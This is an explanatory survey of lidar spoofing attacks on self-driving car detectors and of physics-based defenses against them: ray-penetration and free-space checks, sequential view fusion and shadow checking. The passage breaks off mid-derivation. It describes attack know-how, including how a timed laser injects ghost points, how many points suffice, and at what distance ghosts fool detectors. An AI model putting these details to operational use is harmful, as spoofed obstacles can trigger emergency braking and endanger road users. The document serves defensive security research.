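# Physics-based consistency checks for detecting spoofed lidar objects

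## How a lidar scan is formed and why detectors accept spoofed objects

Lidar, short for light detection and ranging, is a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Most developers of self-driving cars use it because it gives a 3D picture of the street by day and by night. Software called an object detector processes each scan and draws a 3D box around every car, cyclist or pedestrian it finds, and the vehicle brakes or steers accordingly. The sensor cannot distinguish its own returning light from light sent by another source, so an attacker with a well-timed laser can add points to the scan, and the detector may report a car on an empty stretch of road. Researchers call this attack spoofing and the nonexistent car a ghost object.

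Physics-based consistency checks are programs that test whether a reported object obeys basic rules of optics and motion. A solid car blocks the laser rays that reach it, hiding what lies behind it. It returns more points when it is near than when it is far, and it does not vanish between one scan and the next. A few dozen false points tend to break at least one of these rules. Experiments published in 2020 showed that three leading detectors had not learned these rules from their training data, though detectors could in principle do so.

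### From a laser pulse to a point cloud

A spinning lidar carries a stack of lasers on a rotating head, each paired with a light detector. Velodyne's *VLP-32C User Manual* (2018) describes a model with 32 such pairs. The sensor notes the moment and direction of each pulse, the pulse travels until it hits something, and the paired detector notes when the reflected light arrives and how strong it is. This is the time-of-flight method. The light covers the distance twice, so

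distance = speed of light × elapsed time / 2

An echo from a car 6 m away comes back after 40 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the point by 15 cm. An attacker needs that timing precision to place a false point at a chosen distance.

A single pulse can produce several echoes because the beam widens as it travels. Part of the beam may hit the edge of a car while the rest continues to a wall. The VLP-32C keeps the brightest echo in "strongest" mode, the latest echo in "last" mode, and two echoes in "dual" mode if the surfaces are at least a meter apart. In the two single-return modes, each ray yields at most one distance. If no light comes back, as when the laser points at the sky, the sensor records a distance of zero.

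Each recorded point thus indicates that something reflects light at that distance and, almost always, that the straight line from the sensor to that place is empty. The second conclusion is slightly weaker because a sensor in strongest mode may have discarded a faint echo from something closer, but the checks still rely heavily on it.

From the distance r, the horizontal angle θ (azimuth) and the vertical angle φ (elevation), software computes an ordinary position in space:

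x = r cos φ cos θ,  y = r cos φ sin θ,  z = r sin φ

The points from one full turn of the lidar's head make up a sweep and form the point cloud. *Vision meets Robotics*, by Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, describes the sensor used to record KITTI, a set of street recordings made around Karlsruhe in 2011. The 2020 experiments used scans from KITTI. The sensor has 64 beams, turns ten times a second and delivers about 120,000 points per sweep, each stored as x, y and z coordinates and a reflectance value. Human annotators drew 3D boxes around the vehicles and people in view.

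### The front view, the frustum and ray coverage

A point cloud is a bare list. As Kim and Kaur (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*, stress, its points come in no fixed order, have no built-in neighbors and lie unevenly across the scene. The rays that produced them do have an order, and software can recover it by sorting the points into an image with one pixel per ray direction. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, give the projection for this front view:

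column = ⌊ arctan(y, x) / Δθ ⌋

row = ⌊ arctan(z, √(x² + y²)) / Δφ ⌋

Here Δθ and Δφ are the horizontal and vertical angles between neighboring rays, the two-argument arctangent gives the angle in the correct quadrant, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. Some sensors space their beams unevenly, so a constant Δφ is inaccurate for them. In *ATLAS*, a benchmark of simulated lidar attacks, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) instead assign each point to the nearest of 64 actual beam angles. With their horizontal step of 0.1358°, a sweep becomes an image 2,651 columns wide and 64 rows high, or about 170,000 cells.

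A car's frustum is the wedge of space that contains every ray from the sensor aimed at the car's bounding box. From above, it looks like a slice of pie with the sensor at the tip and the two cuts running just past the car's left and right edges. Its floor and ceiling graze the bottom and top of the car. The box divides the frustum into three parts: the space between the sensor and the box, the space inside the box and the space behind it.

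In the front view, the same car is a patch of pixels. Suppose the patch is six columns wide and four rows high, the car is 6 m away, and a wall stands at 20 m. If the car is genuine, nearly all 24 pixels hold distances of about 6 m. If it is a ghost built from three false points, three pixels hold 6 m and the other 21 hold 20 m, because those rays passed through the supposed car and hit the wall. Ray coverage is the share of rays aimed at the object's visible outline that return a point from it. It is close to 100% for the genuine car and 12.5% for the ghost. Real cars fall somewhat short of full coverage because transparent and light-absorbing surfaces may return nothing.

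### From points to bounding boxes

The detector is a neural network trained on scans with human-drawn boxes. For each object it outputs a box, a class such as "car" and a confidence score, and the software discards boxes whose score falls below a threshold. Sun and colleagues tested three detectors of different design:

- Apollo 5.0, from the Chinese company Baidu, flattens the point cloud into a map seen from above and groups the map's cells into objects.
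- PointPillars, which the open-source driving platform Autoware adopted, sorts the points into vertical columns and learns features for each column.
- PointRCNN works on the individual points, proposes boxes around clusters of them and then refines the boxes.

None of these arranges the points by ray. The free space that each measurement implies can still be derived from the geometry, but the network would have to do this itself, and nothing in its training requires it.

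### How a false point enters the scan

In the spoofing device that Sun and colleagues used, a photodiode detects pulses from the victim's lidar. A delay circuit then waits for a set time before triggering an infrared laser, whose light reaches the sensor during a later measurement cycle. A longer delay puts the false point farther away, and the timing also determines which ray it lands on. The scheme relies on the lidar firing on a predictable schedule.

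A false point normally replaces a real one. In strongest mode, the sensor keeps only the brightest echo on each ray, and a laser aimed straight at the sensor is easily brighter than light scattered back from a wall. The experiments in *You Can't See Me* (2022) used this effect to delete real objects. The false echoes replaced the real ones, and the sensor then discarded the false echoes because they were below its minimum range. On a real sensor, brightness matters as well as distance, but simulations often use a simpler rule. In *ATLAS*, the nearest return on a ray takes priority. A false point behind every real surface on its ray disappears, and the nearest real point behind a false one survives as a second echo in only 1% of cases.

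Most papers on defenses assume the attacker that Sun and colleagues defined from their laboratory measurements. This attacker can place at most 200 false points in a sweep, all within a horizontal angle of 10°, and wants the victim's detector to report a car 5 to 8 m ahead. The laser may be at the roadside or in a car in the next lane. A spoofed car that close can cause the victim to make an emergency stop at speed, or keep it stopped at a traffic light indefinitely.

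In KITTI scans, a real car at that distance returns about 2,000 points and spans about 15°, so the attacker can't fill the car's outline or even span its full width. The comparison is inexact because the laboratory measurements came from a 16-beam Velodyne VLP-16, while the KITTI scans came from a 64-beam sensor. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports that later spoofing hardware can produce about 7,000 points across 83°.

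### What happened when researchers moved real cars

*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) described an attack that fooled an earlier version of Apollo about 75% of the time, and as few as 60 points could be enough. The attackers found patterns that worked by using full access to the detector and an optimization procedure to shape the points. This did not explain why any pattern of 60 points should pass for an object that ought to return 2,000, and the later work began with that question.

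Sun and colleagues noticed that real cars sometimes return very few points, either because another object hides most of the car or because the car is far away. Since a detector has to recognize such cars, they hypothesized that it might recognize the same few points anywhere, including right in front of the vehicle, where neither occlusion nor distance could explain why there are so few.

To test the case of hidden cars they picked 100 KITTI scans at random, each with one partly hidden car, and recorded the confidence score s that each of the three detectors gave it. Then they cut out the car's points and moved them to a spot 5 to 8 m ahead of the sensor. The move turns the points about the vertical axis by an angle θ and shifts them by τ along the line of sight. If α is the direction in which the car originally stood, then

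x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ + τ cos(θ + α)

y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ + τ sin(θ + α)

Height, brightness and the number of points stay the same. The researchers made sure that nothing stood between the sensor and the new position, so no obstruction could explain the missing parts of the car. They ran the detectors again to get a new score s′ and computed the relative change |s′ − s| / s.

All three detectors still reported every one of the moved cars. For 99.5% of them the confidence changed by less than 10%.

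The test with distant cars followed the same steps, using 100 cars more than 30 m away. The number of rays that strike an object falls roughly with the square of its distance, so a car at 6 m should return about 25 times as many points as the same car at 30 m. The moved cars kept only their original, sparse points, but all three detectors again reported every car, and confidence changed by less than 7.5% in 99.5% of cases. In one example, a cluster of 38 points spanning less than 5° was detected as a complete car 6 m away.

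Sun and colleagues trace the two results to different features of detector design. Traffic constantly hides parts of cars, so a useful detector must infer a whole car from its visible part. But the obstacle hiding the rest may stand several meters in front of the car, and convolutional networks respond mainly to patterns of points that lie close together. The network therefore learns to complete the car from the visible fragment alone, whether or not anything is in the way. In the front view, the obstacle and the fragment would be next to each other.

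Designers build the networks to recognize a car the same way at any distance. Apollo 5.0 leaves location out of its input features, and PointRCNN measures points from the center of each proposed box. This helps with ordinary driving, but it discards the information needed to detect that a nearby car has far too few points.

The tests with moved cars leave little doubt that the insensitivity is real. The explanation rests more on reasoning about the architectures, and another experiment complicates it. Sun and colleagues rebuilt two networks, MV3D and MVF, that combine the front view with other layouts, and both were as easy to fool as plain PointPillars. They found that the overhead or 3D features dominated the decision, so giving a network the front view is evidently not enough to make it use that view.

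### An attack that needs no access to the detector

If a fragment of a partly hidden car fools the detector wherever it is placed, an attacker doesn't need to study the victim's software. Sun and colleagues collected 100 fragments of real cars from KITTI, each with 5 to 200 points. They made another 100 by simulating a lidar scan of a computer model of a car in various poses and degrees of concealment. They moved each set of points to the near front, shifted every point onto the closest real ray direction, trimmed the set to what their hardware could produce, and merged it with the scan. They counted an attack as successful if the detector reported a vehicle at the target location with a score above its normal threshold.

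Across about 15,000 KITTI scans, attacks with more than 60 points succeeded over 80% of the time on all three detectors, and the rate leveled off at around 85% above 80 points. The computer-generated fragments did about as well as the real ones. The attack still succeeded around 70% of the time when random distortions displaced points by about 10 cm. By contrast, none of the 20 patterns optimized against Apollo 5.0 with the 2019 method fooled PointPillars or PointRCNN.

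Almost all of this work was done in software. In the one physical test, the researchers fired two of the patterns, one of 140 points and one of 47, into a real lidar in the laboratory and pasted the recorded points into KITTI scans. The attack succeeded 88% of the time on Apollo 5.0, 98% on PointPillars and 75% on PointRCNN. Two patterns are a small sample, and the researchers did not test the laser on a moving car.

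Two side experiments suggest that better training alone would not solve the problem. The researchers attacked PointPillars and PointRCNN at successive stages of training and found that the attack succeeded more often as the detectors grew more accurate. They also retrained both networks on scans with spoofed 60-point fragments added in unobstructed places. Attack success fell only from 84% to 70% on PointPillars and from 88% to 80% on PointRCNN, while accuracy on the "hard" KITTI category, which contains the most heavily hidden cars, dropped by more than 10%. Retraining had apparently made the networks less likely to accept any fragment, including genuine ones, and on a busy street that loss outweighs the gain in security. This is a good reason to check the physics outside the network, as the same paper does with a defense named CARLO.

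### Newer detectors

The three detectors of 2020 are now old, and the best recent evidence comes from *ATLAS*, which covers nine detectors published between 2021 and 2026. Several of them combine up to 32 successive sweeps, and one adds camera images. Zhang, Panse and colleagues replayed lidar traces of real vehicles into scans from the Waymo Open Dataset, which is much larger than KITTI. Some of the spoofed vehicles kept a constant position relative to the victim's car, while others stayed at a fixed place on the road as the car approached. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the nine detectors.

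| False points per sweep | Ghost keeps pace with the car | Ghost stays at a fixed place |
|---|---|---|
| 100–200 | 7–14% | 14–23% |
| 300–500 | 12–31% | 26–49% |
| 500–1,000 | 10–39% | 32–54% |

These figures are lower than the earlier 80%, but they don't show that detectors have improved, because the tests were different. The ghosts stood 15 to 20 m ahead (those at a fixed place started farther away and ended at that distance), compared with 5 to 8 m in 2020. An attack also succeeded only if the predicted box overlapped the ghost's true box by at least 0.7, measured as the volume they share divided by the total volume they cover. A detector that reported a phantom car with a badly placed box would count as fooled in the 2020 tests but as robust in these. Nobody seems to have tested the new networks with the old attack and the old criterion.

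Comparisons within *ATLAS* are safer, and they agree with the older finding about accuracy. CenterPoint, the weakest of the nine detectors on clean scans, accepted 32% of the ghosts in the hardest fixed-place setting. MSF-8f, which combines eight sweeps and ranks third on clean scans, accepted 54%. The relation is not perfect, since PTT, the most accurate detector, accepted 50%. Camera images gave little protection. LoGoNet, which merges them with the lidar data, accepted 37%. A stricter confidence threshold would not remove the problem either, because for most of the detectors at least a fifth of the phantom detections scored above 0.7.

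Zhang, Panse and colleagues suspect that detectors accept spoofed objects because of a common training shortcut. To add training examples, developers copy the points of labeled cars from one scan and paste them into another, often without removing the background points that the pasted car would hide. The network is therefore trained to detect thousands of physically impossible cars as real ones. This explanation is plausible and more specific than the general insensitivity that Sun and colleagues described, but the evidence is indirect. When the researchers added a memory module to one detector, PHiM, to filter each scan before detection, spoofed objects succeeded more often in five of six settings. They infer that errors building up over time are unlikely to be the main cause, which leaves pasting as the remaining explanation. Training the same detector with and without pasted cars would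 test this more directly, but *ATLAS* does not report such a test.

An injection that succeeds in simulation also needs a laser that can deliver it. In *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) judge that limited point counts, narrow injection angles and countermeasures in newer lidars restrict what an attacker can do on the road. They consider ghost objects closer than 5 m still difficult to inject against modern sensors and robust detectors. A moving ghost at medium range seems more practical to them, because the vehicle may predict that the ghost will collide with it and brake hard.

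## Checking whether laser rays pass through the object

Because retraining the detectors helped so little, Sun and colleagues built CARLO (short for "occlusion-aware hierarchy anomaly detection") as a separate program that runs after detection. CARLO takes the detector's boxes, the point cloud and the list of ray directions, and sorts the boxes into valid and spoofed. It doesn't change the detector, so a developer can add it even to software whose inner workings are secret.

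If a ray returns a point from behind a supposed car, it must have passed through air or glass inside the car's bounding box. A few such rays are normal, since light passes through windows and a real car doesn't fill the corners of its box, but nearly every ray passes through a spoofed car. CARLO measures this with a slow test that maps the empty space inside the box and a fast test that only counts points.

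### Mapping the free space inside the box

The slow test, free space detection, has four steps:

1. Select every ray in the box's frustum.
2. Divide the frustum into cubes 0.25 m on a side and mark all of them as occluded, meaning that they may be solid or hidden.
3. For each ray, trace the line from the sensor to the point that the ray recorded, and mark every cube on the line as free. The tracing uses a 3D version of Bresenham's algorithm, a standard graphics routine that lists the grid cells a line crosses.
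4. Combine the free cubes from all the rays and compute the share of the box that they fill.

For a box B that contains |B| cubes, the free-space ratio is

f = (1 / |B|) × Σ FS(c), summed over all cubes c in B

where FS(c) is 1 if at least one ray crossed the cube and 0 otherwise. A box 4 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high holds about 690 cubes. If a real car fills it, most rays stop at the first metal surface and the cubes behind that surface keep their original mark, so f is low. If the box holds only a ghost, rays cross almost all of the cubes and f is close to 1.

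The test marks every cube as occluded at the start, which lets real cars with few points pass. If a van hides most of a car, the rays that hit the van never reach the car's box, so the cubes behind the van remain occluded. The car has few points but also little free space, so it passes. If its points are moved to an open stretch of road, as in the experiments with moved cars, the rays that the van used to block pass through the box, and f rises although the car has the same points. A distant car moved close to the sensor also fails, because its points are too far apart to stop the rays between them.

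To find a threshold, Sun and colleagues computed f for the labeled cars in the KITTI training scans and for 600 new ghosts generated from a computer model of a car. They found that f was below a value b for every genuine car and above a higher value, a, for every ghost. The two groups remained separate when the researchers repeated the comparison with boxes as inaccurate as a detector's, and they set the threshold halfway between a and b. *Exorcising ''Wraith''* (2023), a paper on a rival defense, reports new tests of free space detection with thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7.

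The drawback is that the test is slow. In C++ on a desktop processor, it took about 100 ms per vehicle, as long as the KITTI lidar takes to complete a sweep. Checking ten cars would take one processor about a second.

### Counting the points behind the box

The fast test, laser penetration detection, skips the tracing and considers only where the rays end. It sorts the points in the frustum into those in front of the box, those inside it and those behind it, and computes the penetration ratio

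g = N(behind) / (N(in front) + N(inside) + N(behind))

where N is the number of points in each part. The calculation suits a graphics card, on which it took about 5 ms per box.

An example with invented numbers shows how the ratio behaves. Suppose the sensor is 1.7 m above the road, the near face of the box is 6 m away, and the box has the dimensions given above. Of the rays aimed at the box, 2,000 return a point, and none of these points is in front of the box. This count is of a realistic size, since *Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 2,040 points in the boxes of KITTI cars 5 to 10 m away.

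If the car is real and the box fits it well, perhaps 1,850 of the 2,000 rays stop at the car. The other 150 go through the windows or past the rounded corners and end farther away. The penetration ratio is 150 / 2,000, or about 0.08.

If the box holds a ghost of 60 points, the other 1,940 rays continue. Were all of them to end behind the box, the ratio would be 0.97. But the sensor is above the road and many of its rays slope downward. A ray that crosses the near face at height h (in meters) reaches the road at a distance of

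6 × 1.7 / (1.7 − h) meters

so every ray that enters below about 0.68 m hits the road within 10 m, directly under the box. These points lie on the floor of the box, and a box drawn a few centimeters too low contains all of them. If there are 700, the test counts 760 points inside a box that holds nothing but 60 false points and air, and the ghost's ratio falls to 0.62.

Errors in the box also raise a real car's ratio. Suppose the detector draws the box 30 cm too far to one side. This box still overlaps the car's true box by 0.71, which counts as a correct detection in KITTI. But a sixth of the frustum, around 330 rays, runs past the side of the car. If 120 of these rays hit the road under the box and 210 end beyond it, the car's ratio doubles to 0.17.

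| Invented case | Points inside the box | Points behind the box | Penetration ratio g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real car, accurate box | 1,850 | 150 | 0.08 |
| Real car, box 30 cm to one side | 1,665 | 335 | 0.17 |
| Ghost, if no ray hit the road under the box | 60 | 1,940 | 0.97 |
| Ghost, with 700 road points inside the box | 760 | 1,240 | 0.62 |

In this example, the gap between car and ghost shrinks from about 0.9 to 0.45. In the KITTI data, the ratios of genuine cars and ghosts were separate with accurate boxes but overlapped once Sun and colleagues allowed for the detector's errors. They traced the overlap to points from the road surface. Free space detection largely avoids this problem because it uses the whole path of each ray. A ray that ends on the road under the box has still crossed air inside the box, and the cubes along its path count as free.

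### Sending only the doubtful boxes to the slow test

CARLO runs the fast test on every box and the slow test only where the fast one is inconclusive. Let a′ be the lowest penetration ratio found among ghosts and b′ the highest found among genuine cars. Since the ranges overlap, a′ is smaller than b′. With a small safety margin ε, the rule is:

- If g is below a′ − ε, accept the box as a real vehicle.
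- If g is above b′ + ε, reject it as spoofed.
- Otherwise, compute f. Accept the box if f is below (a + b) / 2 and reject it if not.

The combined procedure took 8.5 ms per vehicle on average. If the fast test takes 5 ms and the slow one another 100 ms, only about one box in thirty needed the slow test. This estimate is rough because the two times come from different processors. Even with this average, a single scan with several doubtful boxes could delay the software for longer than a sweep.

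In 2020 Sun and colleagues found no physical check of this kind in the open-source driving platforms. Autoware now has one that resembles free space detection on a flat map, in *detected_object_validation*, a package for removing obvious false detections. According to the documentation page *occupancy grid based validator*, the program uses an occupancy grid, an overhead map that records which patches of ground are free. It lays each detected object over the map, computes what share of the object's area is not free, and deletes the object if that share is low. Searching a flat map takes less computation than searching a 3D grid, but a flat map has no information about height. The package targets false detections in general, and a spoofed car on open road is one example.

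### How well CARLO worked

Sun and colleagues repeated their attack on Apollo 5.0, PointPillars and PointRCNN with CARLO checking the detectors' output. The mean attack success rate fell from about 80% to 5.5%, and it stayed below 9.5% even for the largest ghosts. CARLO's recall, the share of reported ghosts that it caught, was about 95%. The thresholds are credible mainly because the researchers set them on the training scans and measured attack success on other scans. The same program generated the synthetic ghosts for both stages, but the test also included fragments of real cars.

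The ghosts that passed the check had badly fitting boxes, which moved f and g into the range of genuine vehicles. Sun and colleagues observed that these errors occurred at random places in the scans and concluded that an attacker would find them hard to exploit. That seems reasonable if the attacker needs one particular ghost to pass, but less so if the attacker can keep trying, since a vehicle's lidar makes ten sweeps a second as it passes a roadside laser.

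Precision was at least 99.5% for all three detectors, so at most one rejected box in 200 was a real car. The researchers inspected the mistakes by hand and found that all of them were vehicles at least 40 m away, too far to affect what the car does next. The number of wrong rejections per scan gives a better idea of the error rate, because precision rises with the number of ghosts, and the researchers put one into every scan, whereas an ordinary drive has none. If each scan held one ghost and the detector reported 80% of them, a precision of 99.5% would mean about four wrongly rejected cars per thousand scans, or one every 25 seconds at ten scans a second. Losing a distant car for a tenth of a second is usually harmless.

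The effect on the detector's overall accuracy is stronger evidence. KITTI measures accuracy by average precision, which rises when a detector finds labeled cars and falls when it reports others. KITTI also sorts cars into easy, moderate and hard by how much of each is visible. On moderate cars, PointPillars scored 76.87% without an attack and 56.69% under attack. With CARLO it scored 78.60%, slightly above its original score because CARLO also removed ordinary mistakes, such as a flower bed reported as a vehicle.

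Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) confirmed the main result in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*. They rebuilt CARLO from its description, since no source code was available, and found that it greatly reduced attack success at 5 to 8 m but was close to random guessing for 200-point ghosts at 30 m. Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *ADoPT*, measured almost equal rates of true and false alarms for CARLO on a different dataset, and Hau and colleagues found it unsuited to pedestrians. The strong figures therefore apply to the case Sun and colleagues designed CARLO for, a spoofed car directly ahead of the vehicle.

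### Trying to beat CARLO by shrinking the box

Sun and colleagues first tested the 2019 attack's optimized patterns against Apollo 5.0. The patterns fooled the unprotected detector more than 95% of the time, but less than 5% of the time with CARLO in place. Against CARLO, they did even worse than the ordinary fragments because the optimization tended to lift the false points slightly, which separated them from their surroundings and made them easier to catch. But the optimization had no information about CARLO, so this test does not show how well CARLO resists an adaptive attack, which would be designed to evade it.

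For the adaptive test, the researchers assumed an attacker who knows how CARLO works and has full access to the detector. With at most 200 points, such an attacker can't block many rays and so can't do much about the number of free cubes. The size of the box, though, depends only on the detector. The researchers therefore tried to make Apollo 5.0 report a car with as small a box as possible. They searched for the rotation θ and the shift τ of the false points that minimized

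L(θ, τ) + λ × V(θ, τ)

where L is the loss from the 2019 attack, which is low when the detector reports a vehicle, V is the volume of the reported box, and λ sets the weight of the second goal against the first.

The attack failed because the search could only rotate and shift the false points as a rigid group, which barely changed the size of the box. A smaller box would not necessarily have helped. If a box full of air shrinks evenly, it loses free and occluded cubes in the same proportion, so f does not change. To succeed, the attack has to tighten the box around the few cubes that the false points shield.

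The test is therefore weak evidence that CARLO can withstand an informed attacker. A stronger search would adjust each point separately, within the laser's limits, and choose where to put the ghost relative to real objects. Sun and colleagues accept that others may devise better attacks. On their project page, *The Phantom of LiDAR-based Perception*, they also say that their defenses carry no guarantee and that an attacker able to inject around 1,500 points could produce a ghost that software could not distinguish from a car. They argue that the vehicle should brake in that case.

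### Sequential view fusion

CARLO corrects the detector's output. The same researchers also tried to build a detector that would not detect ghosts as objects, by having it use the front view. In that view, a partly hidden car is right next to the object that hides it, and a ghost's few pixels are scattered among background pixels. A network that responds to local patterns could therefore learn to recognize both patterns.

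A detector that uses only the front view is not accurate enough, because the same car covers many pixels when near and few when far, and objects overlap. Designers have combined the front view with other views, as in MV3D and MVF, which Sun and colleagues rebuilt on top of PointPillars. MV3D computes one set of features from the front view and another from the overhead map. The original MV3D also uses camera images, which Sun and colleagues left out. MVF groups the points twice, once into vertical columns and once into narrow frustums that spread out from the sensor. In both designs, similar modules process the two views in parallel, and the network then stacks or averages the results.

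On ordinary scans, the rebuilt networks were at least as accurate as plain PointPillars, with 77.12% for MV3D and 79.15% for MVF on moderate-difficulty cars. They were still as easy to fool, because they relied mostly on the overhead or 3D features. The evidence is that replacing all the front-view features with zeros lowered accuracy only a little. This is to be expected, since training rewards correct boxes on scans without ghosts, and the overhead or 3D features are nearly sufficient for that on their own.

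Sequential view fusion, or SVF, changes the order of the steps so that information from the front view reaches the detector before it looks for boxes:

1. A segmentation network, modeled on an existing design called LU-Net, processes the front view and gives each point a score from 0 to 1, its estimated probability of belonging to a vehicle. The network doesn't have to draw boxes or decide which points belong to the same car, and front-view networks do this simpler task well.
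2. The projection formula for the front view identifies the pixel of every 3D point, and the program attaches that pixel's score to the point. A point with three coordinates and a brightness value now has a fifth number.
3. A standard 3D detector, in the experiments PointPillars or PointRCNN, takes these extended points and predicts boxes as usual.

If the segmentation works, a spoofed fragment still has the shape of part of a car, but its points have low scores. The detector could still ignore the scores, so the researchers repeated the experiment of replacing the front-view information with zeros. This reduced accuracy more than it had in MV3D and MVF, which indicates that the trained detector did rely on that information.

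Against the same attack, SVF reduced the mean success rate to about 2.3%, less than half of CARLO's 5.5%. The rate stayed below 4.5% on both detectors, even with the largest ghosts. Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt SVF for PointPillars and again found a large reduction at 5 to 8 m.

The improvement has a price in ordinary accuracy. The table shows average precision for cars in KITTI.

| Detector | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
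|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 86.56% | 76.87% | 72.09% |
| PointPillars with CARLO | 86.57% | 78.60% | 73.55% |
| PointPillars with SVF | 85.93% | 74.12% | 70.19% |
| PointRCNN | 88.80% | 78.58% | 77.64% |
| PointRCNN with CARLO | 88.91% | 78.61% | 77.63% |
| PointRCNN with SVF | 88.12% | 76.56% | 74.81% |

SVF lost two to three percentage points in most of the moderate and hard cases, far less than the loss from retraining on spoofed examples. Sun and colleagues attribute SVF's loss to its two-stage training. The segmentation network's scores are distributed differently on new scans than on its training scans, so the detector learns from scores unlike those it later receives. They expect finer tuning to recover the loss, and they checked by hand that the additional missed cars were not directly ahead of the vehicle.

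Hau and colleagues are more concerned about the loss of accuracy, arguing that a detector that misses real objects may be more dangerous than one that reports nonexistent ones. Their objection has some merit, because the loss of accuracy affects every trip and an attack may never happen. How much it matters depends on where the missed cars are. Missing a car 30 m away may not matter on a slow city street but may be critical at higher speed, and average precision doesn't distinguish between these cases.

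The other drawback of SVF is that a developer has to change the detector's input and retrain it from scratch, whereas CARLO needs only a few thresholds. Sun and colleagues could not build an SVF version of Apollo 5.0 because the public model uses its own labels, which don't match KITTI's. Hallyburton and colleagues tested SVF only on PointPillars because the changes were not possible with all of their detectors. *Exorcising ''Wraith''* adds that SVF requires this work for every detector, whereas a separate checking program, once trained, can serve several. This may be a minor burden for a company that retrains its detector regularly anyway, but it probably rules SVF out for one that buys its detector from a supplier.

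Sun and colleagues focused their security tests of SVF on the segmentation network. They first tested the optimized patterns that had fooled Apollo 5.0. The average score of the false points never reached 0.08, compared with about 0.73 for points from real vehicles. Assuming an attacker who knows the design, they then searched for the rotation and shift that would maximize the average score. They found no pattern that reached 0.2, a result also reported in the workshop version of their paper.

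The gap between 0.2 and 0.73 is large, but this search was limited in the same way as the one against CARLO, because it moved the false points only as a rigid group. Neural networks are often easy to fool when an attacker can adjust each part of the input separately, and SVF adds a second neural network. The formula also included only the segmentation score, so the researchers did not search for points that would fool both networks at once. CARLO's rule is simple enough that one can work out what an attacker would have to do, which is make enough rays stop inside the box. An attacker limited to 200 points could not do this for a nearby car on open road, but spoofing hardware has improved since then, as *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) notes.

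## Checking the empty region behind the object

A solid object leaves an empty region behind it in the point cloud because it blocks the rays that would have reached the ground there. This region is the object's shadow, and it has the same shape as the shadow a lamp at the sensor's position would cast. Most rays still reach the road behind a spoofed object, so road points fill the area where the shadow should be.

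Hau and colleagues built Shadow-Catcher to test for this difference. Like CARLO, it is a separate program that checks the detector's boxes, but it ignores the points inside a box and examines only the ground behind it. They chose this approach mainly to catch small ghosts, such as pedestrians and cyclists, as well as cars.

### CARLO's trouble with pedestrians

A KITTI pedestrian 5 to 10 m away has an average of 455 points in its box, less than a quarter of a car's 2,040. An attacker who can spoof 200 points can therefore produce almost half as many as a real person would return. A pedestrian's box also contains a lot of empty space beside the arms and between the legs, so many rays pass through it even when the person is real.

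In an appendix, Hau and colleagues rebuilt CARLO's two tests and applied them to pedestrians. For the fast test, they computed the penetration ratio of the genuine pedestrians in KITTI and of 200 ghosts placed 6 m ahead. The two distributions overlapped between 0.5 and 0.8, so CARLO would have to send every pedestrian in that range to the slow test.

To examine the slow test, free space detection, Hau and colleagues moved the points of 60 real pedestrians to a distance of 6 m. They then made a second set of copies with only 60 points each. The detector Point-GNN classified all the thinned copies as pedestrians. Free space detection could not separate the two sets, and the free-space ratio was 0 for most pedestrians in both. The researchers explain that a pedestrian's box is small and the points occupy most of it.

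This second result is hard to reconcile with CARLO's definition, which counts a cube as free if even one ray crosses it. A thinned copy with sixty points leaves hundreds of other rays to cross a pedestrian's box at 6 m, so its ratio should be high. The rebuilt program may have differed from the original. The full copies also represented real people at 6 m imperfectly, because a pedestrian recorded at 25 m has too few points when moved that close. The overlap in penetration ratios is better evidence because the genuine pedestrians in that comparison stayed where the sensor had recorded them.

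### Do real objects have visible shadows?

Hau and colleagues picked 120 KITTI scans at random, drew each as an overhead map, and outlined by hand every shadow they could assign to a labeled object. They found shadows for 597 of the 607 objects, or 98.3%.

| Object type | Objects | With a shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 444 | 439 |
| Vans | 56 | 55 |
| Pedestrians | 45 | 41 |
| Cyclists | 17 | 17 |
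| All others | 45 | 45 |

The ten exceptions result from the objects' positions. If a person stands right in front of a car, for example, nobody can tell which part of the empty ground is due to the person. Pedestrians account for four of the ten exceptions but only 7% of the objects. The sample of pedestrians is small, but the pattern makes sense because people often stand close to larger things.

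A ghost also leaves some gaps in the ground, since its false points replace real ones. But an attacker with 200 false points can remove at most 200 real ones, and Hau and colleagues counted an average of 859 ground points in a 2 m by 2 m patch of empty road 5 to 10 m away. Ground points thin out quickly with distance, so the researchers rely on the check only within 10 m.

The difference also appeared when the researchers added ghosts to KITTI scans and used the program to outline the shadows. They searched each shadow for clusters of at least six points within 20 cm of one another. Of 2,202 genuine shadows, 86% contained no cluster, compared with 4% of 543 ghost shadows.

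Not all detectors ignore shadows, although Hau and colleagues state that they do. If they did, the shadow would be independent evidence about an object. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues laid a mirror sheet on a road so that the lidar received no points from that patch. PointPillars, trained on KITTI, reported a car there in every scan taken from 10 m away. The researchers attribute this to KITTI's labels, which include 332 cars with no points. The trick failed when they trained the same detector on two other datasets, whose annotators label only objects that contain points. Checking for an empty patch therefore does little to confirm a detection if the patch caused it.

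### Outlining the shadow

Shadow-Catcher first works out where the shadow should be. It views the scene from above, with the sensor at the origin, and takes the four corners of the box on the ground. For a corner at (xᵢ, yᵢ), the line from the sensor has the slope

mᵢ = yᵢ / xᵢ

The lines with the smallest and largest slopes form the two sides of the shadow. Suppose the box around a child straight ahead is half a meter wide and half a meter deep, with its far side 6 m from the sensor. The lines through the near corners, at (5.5, 0.25) and (5.5, −0.25), have the extreme slopes, about 0.045 and −0.045. The shadow is therefore 0.55 m wide where it begins, at the far side of the box, and grows wider with distance.

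Its length follows from the ray that just clears the top of the object. This ray starts at the sensor's height H, passes the object's far side at distance d and height h, and reaches the ground at distance d + l. It falls by H − h over the distance d and by h over the distance l. Since the ray is straight, the two slopes are equal, and

l = d × h / (H − h)

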